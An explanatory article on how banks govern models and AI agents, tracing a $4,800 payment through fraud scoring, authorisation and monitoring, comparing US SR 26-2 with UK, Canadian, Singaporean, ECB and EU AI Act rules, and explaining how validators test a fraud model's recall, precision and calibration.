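# How banks govern AI systems through model-risk management, transaction monitoring and authorisation before execution

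## From a model's score to a bank's action

Banks use models for a large share of their routine decisions, such as whether to lend to an applicant, how much capital to hold against a loan, and whether a payment looks like fraud. Bankers use "model" to mean a quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theory to turn input data into estimates, though supervisors define the term's scope differently. The model produces only an estimate, and another part of the bank has to act on it, for example by releasing money or refusing to. Banks usually put different staff in charge of the estimate and the action.

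The controls over this process developed separately. Model-risk management (MRM) limits harm from wrong or misused models through an inventory, development standards, validation, monitoring and governance. An authorisation gate is a control that must allow a specific action before that action can take effect. Transaction monitoring scans customers' transactions, usually after execution, for signs of money laundering or other crime. All three apply to a single payment, but they leave some steps in its processing uncovered.

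### One payment, in order

A hypothetical bank handles 1,000,000 payments a day, of which 100 are fraudulent. These numbers are round to keep the arithmetic easy and do not estimate any real bank's fraud rate. A customer uses the bank's phone app to request a $4,800 payment to a builder she has never paid before.

The bank first gathers the amount, the builder's account number, the phone she is using, the age of her account and her payments over the past year. A software update could leave the device field blank, or a supplier's feed could arrive a day late, and the payment would then look safer or riskier than it is. The teams that run the feeds should notice an outage. MRM covers the subtler problem of live data that no longer resemble the model's training data. A later authorisation gate is little help here, because it often relies on the same fields as the model.

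The data go into a fraud model, which returns a score, say 0.83 on a scale from 0 to 1. Fraud scoring is a standard use of what *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, 2026) calls classical machine learning. Developers train a model on past transactions with known outcomes, adjusting its internal parameters until it reproduces those outcomes reliably. Fraudsters may have changed their methods since then, or the bank may be misusing the model by applying it to bank transfers when it was built on card purchases. MRM is responsible for addressing both problems, particularly through validation, an independent check that a model is conceptually sound and performs as intended for its stated use. But validators finish this work weeks or months before the customer makes her payment, and nobody in MRM reviews the payment itself.

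A score of 0.83 does nothing by itself. The bank also needs a decision threshold, the score at which its system changes what it does. Suppose this bank releases payments below 0.70, holds them for review from 0.70 to 0.95, and refuses them above that. Her payment goes on hold. Now suppose that a manager, worried about the length of the review queue, had raised the lower threshold to 0.85 the week before. The same model would have given the same score and the payment would have gone straight through. Responsibility for this step is easy to lose. Validators may test a model at the thresholds its developers propose, but the fraud-operations team typically owns the setting afterwards and has its own reasons to move it. (How many honest customers a bank must delay to stop one fraud is a matter of arithmetic, and depends heavily on how rare fraud is.)

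The payment then reaches the authorisation gate, which in practice is several checks. The bank checks whether the customer has proved her identity, whether she has the money, whether the amount is within her daily limit, whether the builder's name appears on a sanctions list, and whether the fraud screen released the payment or held it. Some of these are hard blocks, which the person or system asking to act cannot override. If the builder is on the sanctions list, for example, the customer cannot send the money. Others are soft blocks, warnings that the customer can read and dismiss. The hold on her payment requires human approval, meaning a person's decision that the bank requires before the action proceeds (supervisors call this a human in the loop). An analyst telephones her, she confirms that she wants to pay, and the analyst releases the payment.

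Gates can fail for reasons that have little to do with models. The branch software might skip a limit that the phone app enforces, or somebody might alter the account number between approval and dispatch. Payment operations and technology staff own these weaknesses and test for them as they would in any other bank system. In the hardest case, nothing malfunctions. The "builder" is a fraudster who has deceived the customer, and every identity check passes because she really did give the instruction. Only the fraud screen and the analyst's phone call had a chance of stopping that payment.

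Once the gate allows the payment, the bank posts it to its ledger. It deducts $4,800 from the customer's balance and records the same sum as owed to the builder's bank. The bank could post the payment twice or charge the wrong account. Finance and operations staff find such errors by reconciliation, which means comparing one set of records with another. The layers described so far don't cover these errors, which can occur even when the model is sound and the gate was right to allow the payment. Transaction monitoring looks for crime rather than bookkeeping mistakes.

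Settlement discharges the debt between the two banks, often across accounts that both hold at the central bank. Treasury and payment-operations staff step in if the sending bank is short of funds in its settlement account or the receiving bank rejects the payment. The order of these steps varies. Many banks reserve the customer's money before they screen the payment, and in some payment systems the builder has his money hours before the banks settle with each other. Once the money has gone, the customer's bank generally cannot take it back on its own authority. It has to ask the receiving bank, and by then the builder's account may be empty.

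Monitoring comes last. That night or some days later, the bank's software searches completed transactions for patterns, such as nineteen customers each sending a little under $5,000 to the same new account within a fortnight. If it finds one, it raises an alert, an analyst in the financial-crime team investigates, and the bank may report its suspicion to the authorities. Monitoring can fail because nobody wrote a rule for the pattern, or because nobody read the alert among thousands of others. The compliance function is responsible for both problems, and if the software relies on a model, validators may have examined that model too. Some banks and vendors also use "transaction monitoring" for the fraud screening that runs before a payment leaves, but that screening can stop the payment, so it belongs with the gate.

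### What each layer judges

The gate is a preventive control because it stops an action before it takes effect. Transaction monitoring and reconciliation are detective controls, which find the action afterwards. MRM can keep a bad model out of use, which is a kind of prevention, but it does not stop or find individual payments, so neither label describes its role in payments well.

The deeper difference is that validators judge a model across many cases. At the hypothetical bank, they could estimate its error rates from a year of data, which would contain 365 million payments and 36,500 frauds. Even if those rates were good, the model could still be wrong about the builder. Overall accuracy is also almost useless to a validator, because a "model" that released every payment would be right about 99.99% of this bank's payments and would miss all 100 frauds every day.

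A gate checks one proposed action, such as a $4,800 payment from a particular customer to a particular account. It often has to return a decision within seconds, and good average performance doesn't excuse a wrong decision on that payment. Much of what it checks is fact rather than estimate. For example, the bank can determine whether the payment exceeds the daily limit without a fraud model.

Monitoring assesses patterns across completed transactions. The nineteen payments in the example could each have properly passed the gate, since none was out of order on its own. They are suspicious only as a set, which did not exist when the first customer paid.

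Approval at one layer is therefore weak evidence about the others. A bank can apply a carelessly chosen threshold to a validated model's scores, and a gate can enforce all its rules while a laundering scheme passes through in small transactions. "Pre-execution authorisation" is better understood as a description of a family of controls, though people sometimes treat it as a recognised counterpart to MRM with its own rulebook. Sanctions screening, payment limits, approval by a second employee, limits on trading orders and permission checks on software tools can each block an action before it happens, but they come from different rules, and no single supervisory category contains them.

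Banks divide the work among three lines of defence. The first is the business that owns a risk, the second is the independent function that challenges it, and the third is internal audit, which checks on both. McKinsey's *Evolving model risk management in the age of AI* applies this scheme to AI. The first line owns each use of AI and its risks, including design, deployment, monitoring and incidents. The second line writes the policies, decides which uses count as models, keeps the inventory and carries out validation. In the payment example above, the fraud-operations team that set the threshold sits in the first line and the validators sit in the second. Many banks also have a central AI team that supplies tools and standards, which McKinsey places between the first and second lines, at line one and a half.

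### Where an AI agent enters

In the path just described, a person or a fixed rule determined what happened to the money after the model produced a score. An AI agent is an AI system that plans steps and calls tools to change something outside itself. The Cambridge report describes a cycle in which the agent receives a goal, breaks it into sub-tasks, selects and calls tools such as databases or other software, observes the results and revises its approach.

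An agent could be involved at either end of this payment. The bank might give an agent the queue of held payments. The agent would read the case, look up the builder in a company register, compare the invoice with the amount and then call the tool that releases the money, doing the analyst's job without the telephone call. It would choose among actions instead of producing a single score to compare with a threshold, and validators would find those choices much harder to test than a number between 0 and 1. The gate would now have to check whether the agent has a mandate, which is a recorded grant of authority for this kind of action.

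The customer might also have her own agent send the instruction. Most banks still block external agents from authorising transactions in their systems, according to CNA's *Banks seek to rein in soaring AI agent costs, McKinsey says*, a Reuters interview about McKinsey's annual banking review. Customers seem more willing. In McKinsey's survey of 46,000 retail banking customers, 72% of those who use AI said they would let a banking agent carry out one financial task, though they would cap what it could approve alone at $500, well below the $4,800 for the builder.

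### How many banks use AI and AI agents

The most quoted figure is that 52% of financial firms have adopted agents. Reuters repeated it in a story on TechCentral (2026) when the Financial Stability Board, which monitors risks to the financial system internationally, proposed safeguards for AI. The figure comes from the Cambridge survey, which collected answers from 352 firms (203 fintechs and 149 traditional institutions) between October 2025 and January 2026. Of the firms surveyed, 81% were adopting AI at some level. The 52% for agents combines 29% that were piloting them with 23% at the later stages, which the survey labels scaling or transforming.

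This number is too high for banks because it includes fintechs, whose figure is 57%, against 45% for traditional institutions. The traditional group also includes insurers and other firms that are not banks. Of the 140 traditional institutions in a breakdown in the same report, 32 had deployed agents, 34 were piloting them and 74 were doing neither. Firms volunteered to take part and assessed themselves, and the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance warns that those keener on AI may have been more likely to reply.

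A newer survey gives higher figures. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a joint exercise with the Financial Conduct Authority published on 26 October 2026, drew on 196 banks, insurers, investment firms and others, of which 86% used AI. Questions about agents went to the 105 firms that completed the full survey, and 80% of those had deployed them. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports what the agents were for, and here the picture changes a good deal:

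| Use of agents | Share of the 105 firms |
|---|---|
| Support for a person's decision | 80% |
| Actions within predefined rules | 46% |
| Conditional autonomy, with human approval for certain actions | 22% |
| Broad autonomy | 2% |

A firm could report more than one use. Two per cent of 105 is about two firms. Even counting plans for the coming year, no more than 9% expected to use agents to initiate payments, execute trades or approve customer outcomes; productivity and coding agents were the most common types. So the 80% is compatible with almost no agents handling money such as the $4,800. The gap between 80% and 52% probably reflects both growth during 2026 and differences between the samples, but the two surveys don't provide a way to separate these causes. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) cautions that the UK results describe the participating firms, not the whole sector.

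Studies of banks alone also suggest that agents are still a small part of banks' use of AI. Börsianer's *Banken* (2026) reports that the Boston Consulting Group examined 26 banks considered systemically important, either globally or in their home country, and that agents made up at most a tenth of all AI applications at 88% of them. Deccan Herald's *AI agents in banking* reports, without giving a sample size, that about 23% of Asia-Pacific banks in an Accenture survey used no agents and nearly half were running pilots or had adopted agents in only a few functions.

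Controls are spreading too, but unevenly. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) reports that 84% of firms in the UK survey had a central governance or model-risk forum, but that controls were stronger before deployment than after it. Only about half of the firms reported ongoing monitoring. Just 23% of the Asia-Pacific banks governed agents through a formal lifecycle and access model. In Europe, McKinsey's survey found that fewer than 30% of banks had brought generative and agentic AI into their MRM frameworks. Part of the delay comes from unsettled definitions. Only 32% had revised their definition of a model to account for generative AI, and a bank that has not settled that definition cannot say whether the agent in its payments queue needs validation.

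## Which systems model-risk guidance covers

In April 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance known as SR 11-7. American banks took their definition of a model from it for the next fifteen years. On 17 April 2026, the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced it with guidance that the Federal Reserve calls SR 26-2 and the OCC calls Bulletin 2026-13. The new guidance defines a model more narrowly and excludes generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code) and AI agents. It therefore does not require a bank to validate an AI agent that handles payments, though the bank's other duties may still require it to test the agent.

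### What SR 11-7 established

The Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) defined a model broadly, as any quantitative method, system or approach that used statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theory to turn data into quantitative estimates. The inputs could be an expert's opinions, as long as the output was a number. The agencies listed uses ranging from valuing securities to measuring compliance with a bank's internal limits. A bank could read this guidance to cover a wide range of quantitative tools, according to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell's memo *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026).

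The Federal Reserve and the OCC wrote that a model can do harm for two main reasons. It may contain errors, or a bank may misuse a sound model. Their main remedy was "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by informed people who can get a model changed. They wrote that this depends on incentives, competence and influence. A validator who reports to the model's developer may be competent but lack the incentive and influence to challenge the model.

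Much of the routine that large banks now follow comes from this guidance. Under the Federal Reserve's covering letter, *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), a bank should keep an inventory of models in use, in development or recently retired. People with no stake in the result should generally validate each model, and the bank should review every model at least once a year. The board or its delegates had to approve the bank's model-risk policies annually. SR 11-7 applied to banks of every size, although the agencies expected less of a small bank with a few simple models. When the FDIC adopted the guidance in 2017, it generally exempted banks with less than $1 billion in assets.

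SR 11-7 was formally non-binding, but its repeated mentions of "supervisory expectations" left banks unsure what would happen if they ignored it. The American Banker opinion article *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* adds that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded that SR 11-7 was a rule under the Congressional Review Act. That conclusion concerns whether an agency must submit a document to Congress, and it did not make the guidance enforceable law.

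### What SR 26-2 changed

The agencies added the word "complex" to the definition of a model and dropped mathematical theory from the list of theories that a model might apply. They also excluded simple arithmetic, such as a spreadsheet sum, and deterministic rule-based software (which always gives the same output for the same input) that has no statistical, economic or financial theory behind its design or use. They narrowed "model risk" to adverse financial consequences. In 2011 it covered adverse consequences in general, and the agencies' examples included damage to a bank's reputation.

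A footnote to the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* excludes generative and agentic AI models, which the agencies call "novel and rapidly evolving". The same footnote keeps other AI models in scope, so most of the machine learning that banks have used for years remains covered. The agencies don't define "generative" or "agentic".

Regulators expect SR 26-2 to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in total assets. A smaller bank may still be in scope if it relies heavily on complex models or does business outside traditional community banking. For instance, a $20 billion bank that issues loans nationwide through a phone app could not safely assume that its size puts it out of scope. Sullivan & Cromwell suggest that the $30 billion figure follows the OCC's threshold for community banks.

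The guidance also gives banks more freedom over how they manage the models it still covers. It no longer requires an annual review or sets specific duties for the board. A bank now judges how material each model is from its exposure (how much business depends on the output) and its purpose. If a model is immaterial, the bank may need only to identify it, monitor its performance and watch for changes that would make it material.

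The statement about enforcement has drawn the most attention. The Federal Reserve and the OCC state that non-compliance with the guidance "will not result in supervisory criticism". Supervisory criticism means the findings that examiners issue and expect a bank to fix. In the FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026), non-compliance "alone" will not bring criticism. "Alone" fits better with another footnote in the shared guidance, which still allows supervisory action for violations of law and for unsafe or unsound practices caused by poor management of model risk. An examiner therefore can't criticise a bank merely for skipping a validation that the guidance recommends. But if the bank then lends recklessly because nobody noticed that its credit model had failed, the examiner can act on both the lending and the weak controls behind it.

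Each agency withdrew its older documents under its own numbering. The list combines the FDIC's letter with OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) and the new covering letter, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026):

| Withdrawn document | Federal Reserve | OCC | FDIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model-risk guidance of 2011 | SR 11-7 | Bulletin 2011-12 | FIL-22-2017 |
| Statement on models in anti-money-laundering systems, 2021 | SR 21-8 | Bulletin 2021-19 | FIL-27-2021 |
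| Examination guidance on credit-scoring models, 1997 | – | Bulletin 1997-24 | – |
| "Model Risk Management" booklet of the Comptroller's Handbook | – | Withdrawn | – |

The 2021 statement confirmed that a simple stand-alone tool that flags transactions on a single factor is not a model, and neither is a system that totals branch cash transactions for the reports banks must file. Banks no longer have these examples. Both tools probably fall outside SR 26-2 as well, but a bank now has to work that out from the general definition.

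### Five systems under the US definition

Suppose the hypothetical bank with the $4,800 payment is American and has well over $30 billion in assets. Five of its systems illustrate what model-risk guidance covers and what it leaves out.

Its **fraud score** is in scope. Suppose the bank produces the score by gradient boosting, a method that builds hundreds of small decision trees in sequence, each trained to correct the errors left by the trees before it, and adds up their results. The method is complex and rests on statistical theory, and its output, 0.83, is a quantitative estimate. The score remains in scope even though a trained model of this kind is usually deterministic, giving the same score whenever it receives the same data, because the exclusion applies only to rule-based software with no such theory behind it. The status of the 0.70 threshold is less clear. On its own, it is a rule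 that compares two numbers, but the guidance also covers how a bank uses a model, and the threshold determines most of how the bank uses this score. Validating the score without the threshold would therefore apply the definition too literally.

A **fixed payment limit** is outside the guidance's scope. If a customer may send no more than $10,000 a day, the software adds up her payments and compares the total with $10,000. A bank could have been less sure of this under the 2011 guidance, which listed measuring compliance with internal limits among the uses of models. Suppose the bank chose $10,000 because a statistical model showed that fraud losses climb steeply above that amount. The loss model is then in scope if it is complex enough. A strict reader could argue that the limit no longer qualifies for the exclusion, because its design has a statistical theory behind it. Few banks would want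 to validate the limit on that argument, and it is more sensible to validate the analysis that produced it.

Whether the guidance covers a **sanctions name-matcher** is arguable and depends on how the matcher works, so two banks could buy software for the same job and reach opposite conclusions. A program that looks only for exact matches is not covered. Most banks need something looser because spellings vary, and a common approach counts the single-letter changes that turn one name into another. "Jon Smith" becomes "John Smith" with one insertion. The longer name has ten characters, counting the space, so a simple similarity score would be 1 − 1/10 = 0.9. Because this calculation is mathematical, a bank could reasonably have called the matcher a model in 2011. The definition no longer includes mathematical theory, so the same bank can now reasonably call it rule-based software. But if the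 developers gave rare surnames more weight according to how often each name occurs, or trained the matcher on analysts' past decisions, they used statistics, and the guidance probably still covers it.

Much the same is true of a **chatbot**. One that runs on a large language model is out of scope because it is generative, and one that follows a script (press 1 for a lost card) is out of scope because it is rule-based. A third design uses a machine-learning classifier to estimate the probability that a message concerns, say, a lost card, and then sends an answer that staff wrote beforehand. The classifier produces a quantitative estimate and generates nothing, so it is in scope if the bank considers it complex. The bank would then have to apply MRM to the classifier but not to a language model that replaced it, even though the language model can invent an interest rate. The 2026 exclusion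 may have changed less here than it seems, though, because SR 11-7 covered only models with quantitative output, and a paragraph of text about overdraft fees is not obviously a quantity.

The **payment agent** is out of scope, at least if it uses a language model to plan its steps and call the tool that releases money. The fraud score it reads remains in scope, so a bank has to assess the parts of the system separately. It is arguable whether simpler software counts as an agent. The hypothetical bank's software already releases any payment that scores below 0.70 without human approval. Most people would call that automation, but a vendor might sell it as an "agent", and the agencies have given no test that separates the two. Nothing in the guidance supports letting a bank remove a fraud model from MRM by renaming the product, and a careful bank would keep the model in its inventory whatever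 the vendor calls it.

### A gap or a deferral

Commentators have read the exclusion of generative and agentic AI in two ways. The article in American Banker treats it as a gap. It argues that SR 11-7 suited individual models with a named owner, an independent validator and performance thresholds, whereas agents work in networks where one agent's output becomes another's input. On this view, the agencies were right to remove a framework that fitted such systems badly, but they put nothing in its place. A bank's AI committee and list of approved tools may then provide much less control than they appear to.

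Others read the exclusion as leaving these systems to banks' existing duties. American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, also an opinion article, argues that the technology is changing too fast for a fixed framework, that more guidance is coming, and that existing risk-management expectations apply in the meantime. Sullivan & Cromwell likewise conclude that the excluded systems remain subject to the expectations that apply to banks generally. Patrick Harker, a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, similarly argues in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* (2026) that examiners already have tools they can use.

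The wording suggests deferral. The footnote that excludes these systems also says that a bank's own risk management and governance practices should guide its choice of controls for anything the guidance does not cover. SR 11-7 had a comparable but firmer footnote about qualitative approaches, which fell outside its definition of a model. The agencies wrote in 2011 that such approaches "should also be subject to a rigorous control process", whereas in 2026 they left the degree of rigour to the bank.

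Supervisors' behaviour also suggests that they are deferring the issue rather than neglecting it. CNA's *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*, a Reuters report of 12 June 2026, cites unnamed sources who said that the OCC and the Federal Reserve had begun asking banks in routine examinations to map their use of AI in areas such as lending and sanctions screening. The sources said examiners were relying on existing frameworks, including model-risk management. By October, US regulators were focusing on agents in particular, according to Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026), another Reuters report. They were asking what limits banks place on agents, who approves their actions and how a bank can shut one down.

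Some of the general duties are also becoming looser. Most banks buy their language models from outside companies, so third-party risk guidance is one of the main sources they would rely on instead. The Paypers' *US agencies propose third-party risk guidance* describes a proposal to replace that guidance with a less prescriptive version, under which non-compliance would not by itself trigger supervisory action either. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, urged regulators to scrap related recent policies that raise the threshold for supervisory criticism, arguing that they could obstruct oversight of AI-related risks.

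Deferral is the better description of the law, since a bank whose poor controls let an agent lose customers' money can still face action for unsafe or unsound practice. But the critics are right that, in practice, SR 26-2 gives banks and examiners no agreed standard for judging an agent before a loss occurs. In November 2026 the OCC partly supplied one for its own examiners, in a supervisory framework that it stresses creates no new requirements (OCC's *Super Intelligence*, 2026).

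### The promised request for information

When the agencies issued SR 26-2, they also promised to ask the public about the systems they had left out. The OCC announced a request for information "in the near future" on model-risk management generally and on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. The OCC's risk report that spring repeated the plan in the same words, as Law360's *OCC Says AI Presents A Double-Edged Sword To Banks* notes, and Reuters still described the request as planned on 12 June. The agencies do not appear to have issued it by late November 2026, so its questions are unknown beyond those broad subjects. The request would create no duties, but it would help the agencies decide whether to propose some.

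Two other documents are easy to mistake for the promised one. In March 2021 the agencies asked financial institutions how they used and governed AI, what made it hard to manage, and whether they needed regulators to clarify anything, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Agencies Seek Information on Banks' Use of AI, Machine Learning* (2021). That request predates the spread of chatbots built on large language models, so the answers are of limited use for deciding what to do about agents. More recently, the FDIC published a request for information about how it examines banks' information technology. FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow* reports that the FDIC mentions agentic AI in the request and asks how examiners can distinguish unsafe adoption of new technology from controlled experiments. The request does not address the definition of a model.

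### How other supervisors draw the boundary

Banks that operate across borders face several definitions of which systems the guidance covers. In the United Kingdom, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, set out its expectations in supervisory statement SS1/23. Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI) issued Guideline E-23. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) has proposed guidelines on AI risk management, which cover AI directly instead of starting from models. The European Central Bank (ECB) added a section on machine learning to its guide to internal models, which banks use to calculate how much capital they must hold.

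| Document | What it covers | Legal force | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| SR 26-2 (US) | Complex quantitative models, mainly at banks above $30 billion; no generative or agentic AI | Non-binding; a departure alone brings no supervisory criticism | Issued 17 April 2026 |
| SS1/23 (UK) | All types of model at UK banks, building societies and the largest investment firms, if they have permission to use internal models for capital | Supervisory expectations, not rules | Published May 2023; in effect since 17 May 2024 |
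| E-23 (Canada) | Models, expressly including AI and machine learning, at federally regulated financial institutions | Supervisory expectations, not legislation | Effective 1 May 2027 |
| MAS guidelines (Singapore) | AI at all financial institutions, including generative AI and agents | Guidelines; a breach is no offence but can affect how MAS rates a firm's risk | Proposed November 2025; consultation closed 31 January 2026 |
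| ECB guide (euro area) | Internal capital models at the large banks that the ECB supervises directly | Non-binding, but explains how the ECB applies binding capital law | Revised July 2025 |

The PRA's 2023 text defines a model in almost the same words as SR 11-7, but it allows the output to be qualitative. It also has no exclusion for generative or agentic AI. A chatbot that runs on a language model can therefore count as a model at a bank's London subsidiary while the same chatbot in New York does not. The PRA also goes further on rule-based software, asking firms to consider applying the relevant parts of their MRM framework to complex deterministic methods that materially affect business decisions. The $10,000 limit is too simple to qualify, but a few hundred interlocking rules used to select which payments to hold might.

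E-23 is broad for a similar reason. OSFI defines a model by how it processes data into results, and does not require the results to be numbers. A bank would find it hard to argue that an agent that relies on a language model falls outside that definition. Canadian banks have until May 2027 to prepare.

Under MAS's proposed guidelines, a firm need only decide whether a system is AI, which avoids much of the argument about definitions. The guidelines would clearly cover agents, but they would not cover fixed limits. Firms would have twelve months to comply after MAS publishes a final version. If MAS keeps that period, the guidelines could not take full effect before February 2027.

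The ECB's guide is by far the narrowest. It covers only capital models, so none of the five systems above falls within it. The guide is not binding, but a bank needs the ECB's permission to use an internal model, and the ECB explains in the guide how it will judge the application. A bank that wants to use machine learning has to show, among other things, that people can adequately explain the model's results and that better performance justifies the added complexity. If the bank fails, the ECB can refuse permission. Under SR 26-2, American examiners have no comparable power over a fraud score.

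### The EU AI Act classifies by use

Under the European Union's AI Act, which is binding law, the main obligations for a system that meets the Act's definition of AI depend on its intended use, whether or not it is a model in the banking sense. One of the uses the Act lists as high-risk is evaluating individuals' creditworthiness or establishing their credit scores. That entry exempts AI used to detect financial fraud, and it does not cover lending to companies because it concerns only individuals.

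A provider of a high-risk system must manage the system's risks, control the quality of its training data, document how it works and design it so that people can oversee it. A bank that builds its own credit model has the duties of both provider and user. Breaches can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that entered into force in July 2026, postponed them for credit scoring to 2 December 2027.

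None of the five systems is high-risk under the entry for credit scoring if the bank uses it as described. The exemption covers the fraud score. The payment limit is not AI, and the name-matcher does not assess anyone's creditworthiness. The chatbot and the payment agent are also outside the entry, but either would fall under it if the bank let it decide who gets a loan. The bank must still tell customers who use either one that they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious.

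A bank can use the same gradient-boosting software to train one model on past payments to detect fraud and another on past loans to predict default. In the United States, both models are in scope of SR 26-2, which calls for more rigour where a model is more material. The EU AI Act, by contrast, classes the default model as high-risk but exempts the fraud model from that category.

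## How banks validate machine learning models

Once a bank has classed its fraud score as a model, validators check whether the score is good enough for its intended use. They collect evidence in a rough order, starting with the model's purpose and ending with how it behaves after a change, though they often return to an earlier step after a bad result. The Federal Reserve describes most of these steps in SR 26-2 but leaves each bank to set its own performance thresholds, so two careful validators could test the same model and disagree about whether the bank should use it.

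### Inventory and risk tier

The validator begins with the model's entry in the bank's inventory. For the fraud model, this might list the owner, the version, the data feeds, the types of payment it scores and the systems that use the score. The entry records the model's stated use, which the validator needs to judge any later result, though it isn't evidence that the model is accurate. It can also reveal weaknesses that models share. If the feed that supplies the device field also supplies a login-screening model, one outage would harm both, which someone examining each model separately could easily miss.

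The risk tier reflects how material the model is and determines how much validation work follows. The fraud model scores a million payments a day to protect customers' money, so most banks would put it in the top tier.

### Conceptual soundness and data checks

A model is conceptually sound if its design suits its use. The validator reads the developers' documents and challenges their choice of method, inputs and assumptions. For a fraud model, the validator could start with the definition of fraud. Suppose the developers counted only payments that customers said they had never made. The model would then have learned little about scams in which victims make the payment themselves, such as paying a fake builder. Accuracy tests would not reveal the problem, because the test data would use the same definition.

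Validators can check the design of some models, such as those that price bonds, against financial theory. There is no comparable theory for a fraud model made of a few hundred decision trees. The Federal Reserve accepts that measures of interpretability, or comparison with other models, may be more practical for such models.

Validators check whether the training and test data resemble the payments the model will score. They might trace a sample of records back to the source systems, count the blank fields and compare the mix of customers with the bank's current one. A common fault is leakage, where the training data contain information the bank would not have at the moment of payment, such as the case number staff create after a customer reports a fraud. A model that used this field would look almost perfect in testing but fail in live use, when the field is always empty.

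The recorded outcomes can be wrong too. The hypothetical bank refuses payments that score above 0.95, and it may never learn which of those were fraudulent. If the developers label them all as fraud, they train the next model to repeat the last one's decisions, but leaving them out removes many of the clearest cases. The bank could release a small random sample of these payments, though this would let some frauds through. Some victims also take weeks to notice a fraud, so last week's data will include frauds still recorded as legitimate payments.

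### Outcomes analysis

Outcomes analysis compares the model's output with what happened. Validators use data that the developers held back from training (out-of-sample testing) and data from a later period (out-of-time testing). Out-of-time testing matters for fraud models because criminals change their methods. A random split of one year's payments would put examples of the same scam in both the training and the test data, which would make the model look better prepared for new scams than it is.

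Suppose the validator runs the fraud model on a year of payments and counts every score of 0.70 or more as an alert. The model flags 80% of the frauds, a share that statisticians call recall. It also flags 0.5% of the legitimate payments, which is its false-positive rate. On an average day, the results look like this:

| | Fraudulent | Legitimate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score of 0.70 or more | 80 | 5,000 | 5,080 |
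| Score below 0.70 | 20 | 994,900 | 994,920 |
| All payments | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

The model's precision, the share of its alerts that are fraud, is only about 1.6% (80 ÷ 5,080). It is low because fraud is rare, so 0.5% of the 999,900 legitimate payments is far more than 80% of the 100 fraudulent ones. The model may still be well worth having, because an analyst who works through its alerts will find fraud about 158 times as often as one who picks payments at random.

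Developers often test on samples that contain a higher share of fraud than real payments do, and the validator has to correct for this. If 5% of the test payments were fraudulent, the same recall and false-positive rate would give a precision of about 89%. That figure would be correct for the test sample, but a manager who used it to staff the review queue would have far too few analysts.

The validator also needs to know how precise these estimates are. With 36,500 frauds in the year, the margin of error for recall would be less than half a percentage point either way, but it would be wider for smaller groups. If only 50 of those frauds involved payments to builders, the margin for that group would be about 11 points either way, and the model could perform much worse for the customer in the example even with an overall recall of 80%.

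### Why a good ranking is not a calibrated probability

A score of 0.83 can be read as an 83% chance of fraud only if the model is calibrated, meaning that about 83% of payments with scores near 0.83 are fraudulent. The hypothetical bank's model is badly miscalibrated. If its scores were probabilities, at least 70% of the payments scoring 0.70 or more would be fraudulent, but only 1.6% are.

The same model can still rank payments well. A common measure of ranking is the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen fraud scores higher than a randomly chosen legitimate payment. The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it would not change if the bank halved every score. The builder's payment would then score 0.415 and pass under the 0.70 threshold, but a validator who looked only at the AUC would not detect this.

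How the developers sampled their data could explain the gap. Suppose they kept every fraudulent payment but only one in 500 legitimate ones, so that the model had enough fraud to learn from. The odds of fraud in the training data would then be 500 times the real odds. A score of 0.83 means odds of 0.83 ÷ 0.17, or about 4.9 to 1. Dividing by 500 gives real odds of about 0.0098 to 1, a probability of just under 1%.

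A bank can use an uncalibrated score if it only wants to send the highest-scoring payments to its analysts. But if it multiplies the score by the payment amount to estimate the expected loss, it will get $3,984 for the builder's payment, when the corrected figure is about $46. Validators test calibration by sorting payments into bands by score and comparing the average score in each band with the share that proved fraudulent. Developers can often fix poor calibration by mapping the old scores to new ones, without retraining the model.

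### Comparison with a challenger model

A challenger is a second model that the validator builds or borrows to compare with the one under review. For the fraud model, a natural choice is logistic regression, a simpler method that adds up weighted inputs and converts the total into a probability. The validator should compare the two models at the same number of alerts rather than at the same score, because a score of 0.70 can mean different things in each.

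If, with 5,080 alerts a day, the challenger catches 74 frauds and the more complicated fraud model catches 80, the fraud model catches six more a day, or roughly 2,200 more a year. The bank can weigh that advantage against the difficulty of explaining and maintaining the model. If the challenger had caught 81, the developers would have to justify the added complexity. The payments on which the models disagree are often more useful to a validator than the totals, since a cluster of them may reveal a data error. Agreement between the models is weaker evidence than it seems because both were trained on the same records. If those records omit frauds in which the victim made the payment, both models will miss them.

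### What explanations show a validator

Validators also use explainability methods, which estimate how much each input contributed to a score. A common method, Shapley values, adapts a game-theory rule for dividing joint winnings among players. If the average payment scores 0.05 and the builder's scores 0.83, the method divides the 0.78 difference among the inputs. It might assign 0.40 to the new payee, 0.23 to the amount and 0.15 to the device.

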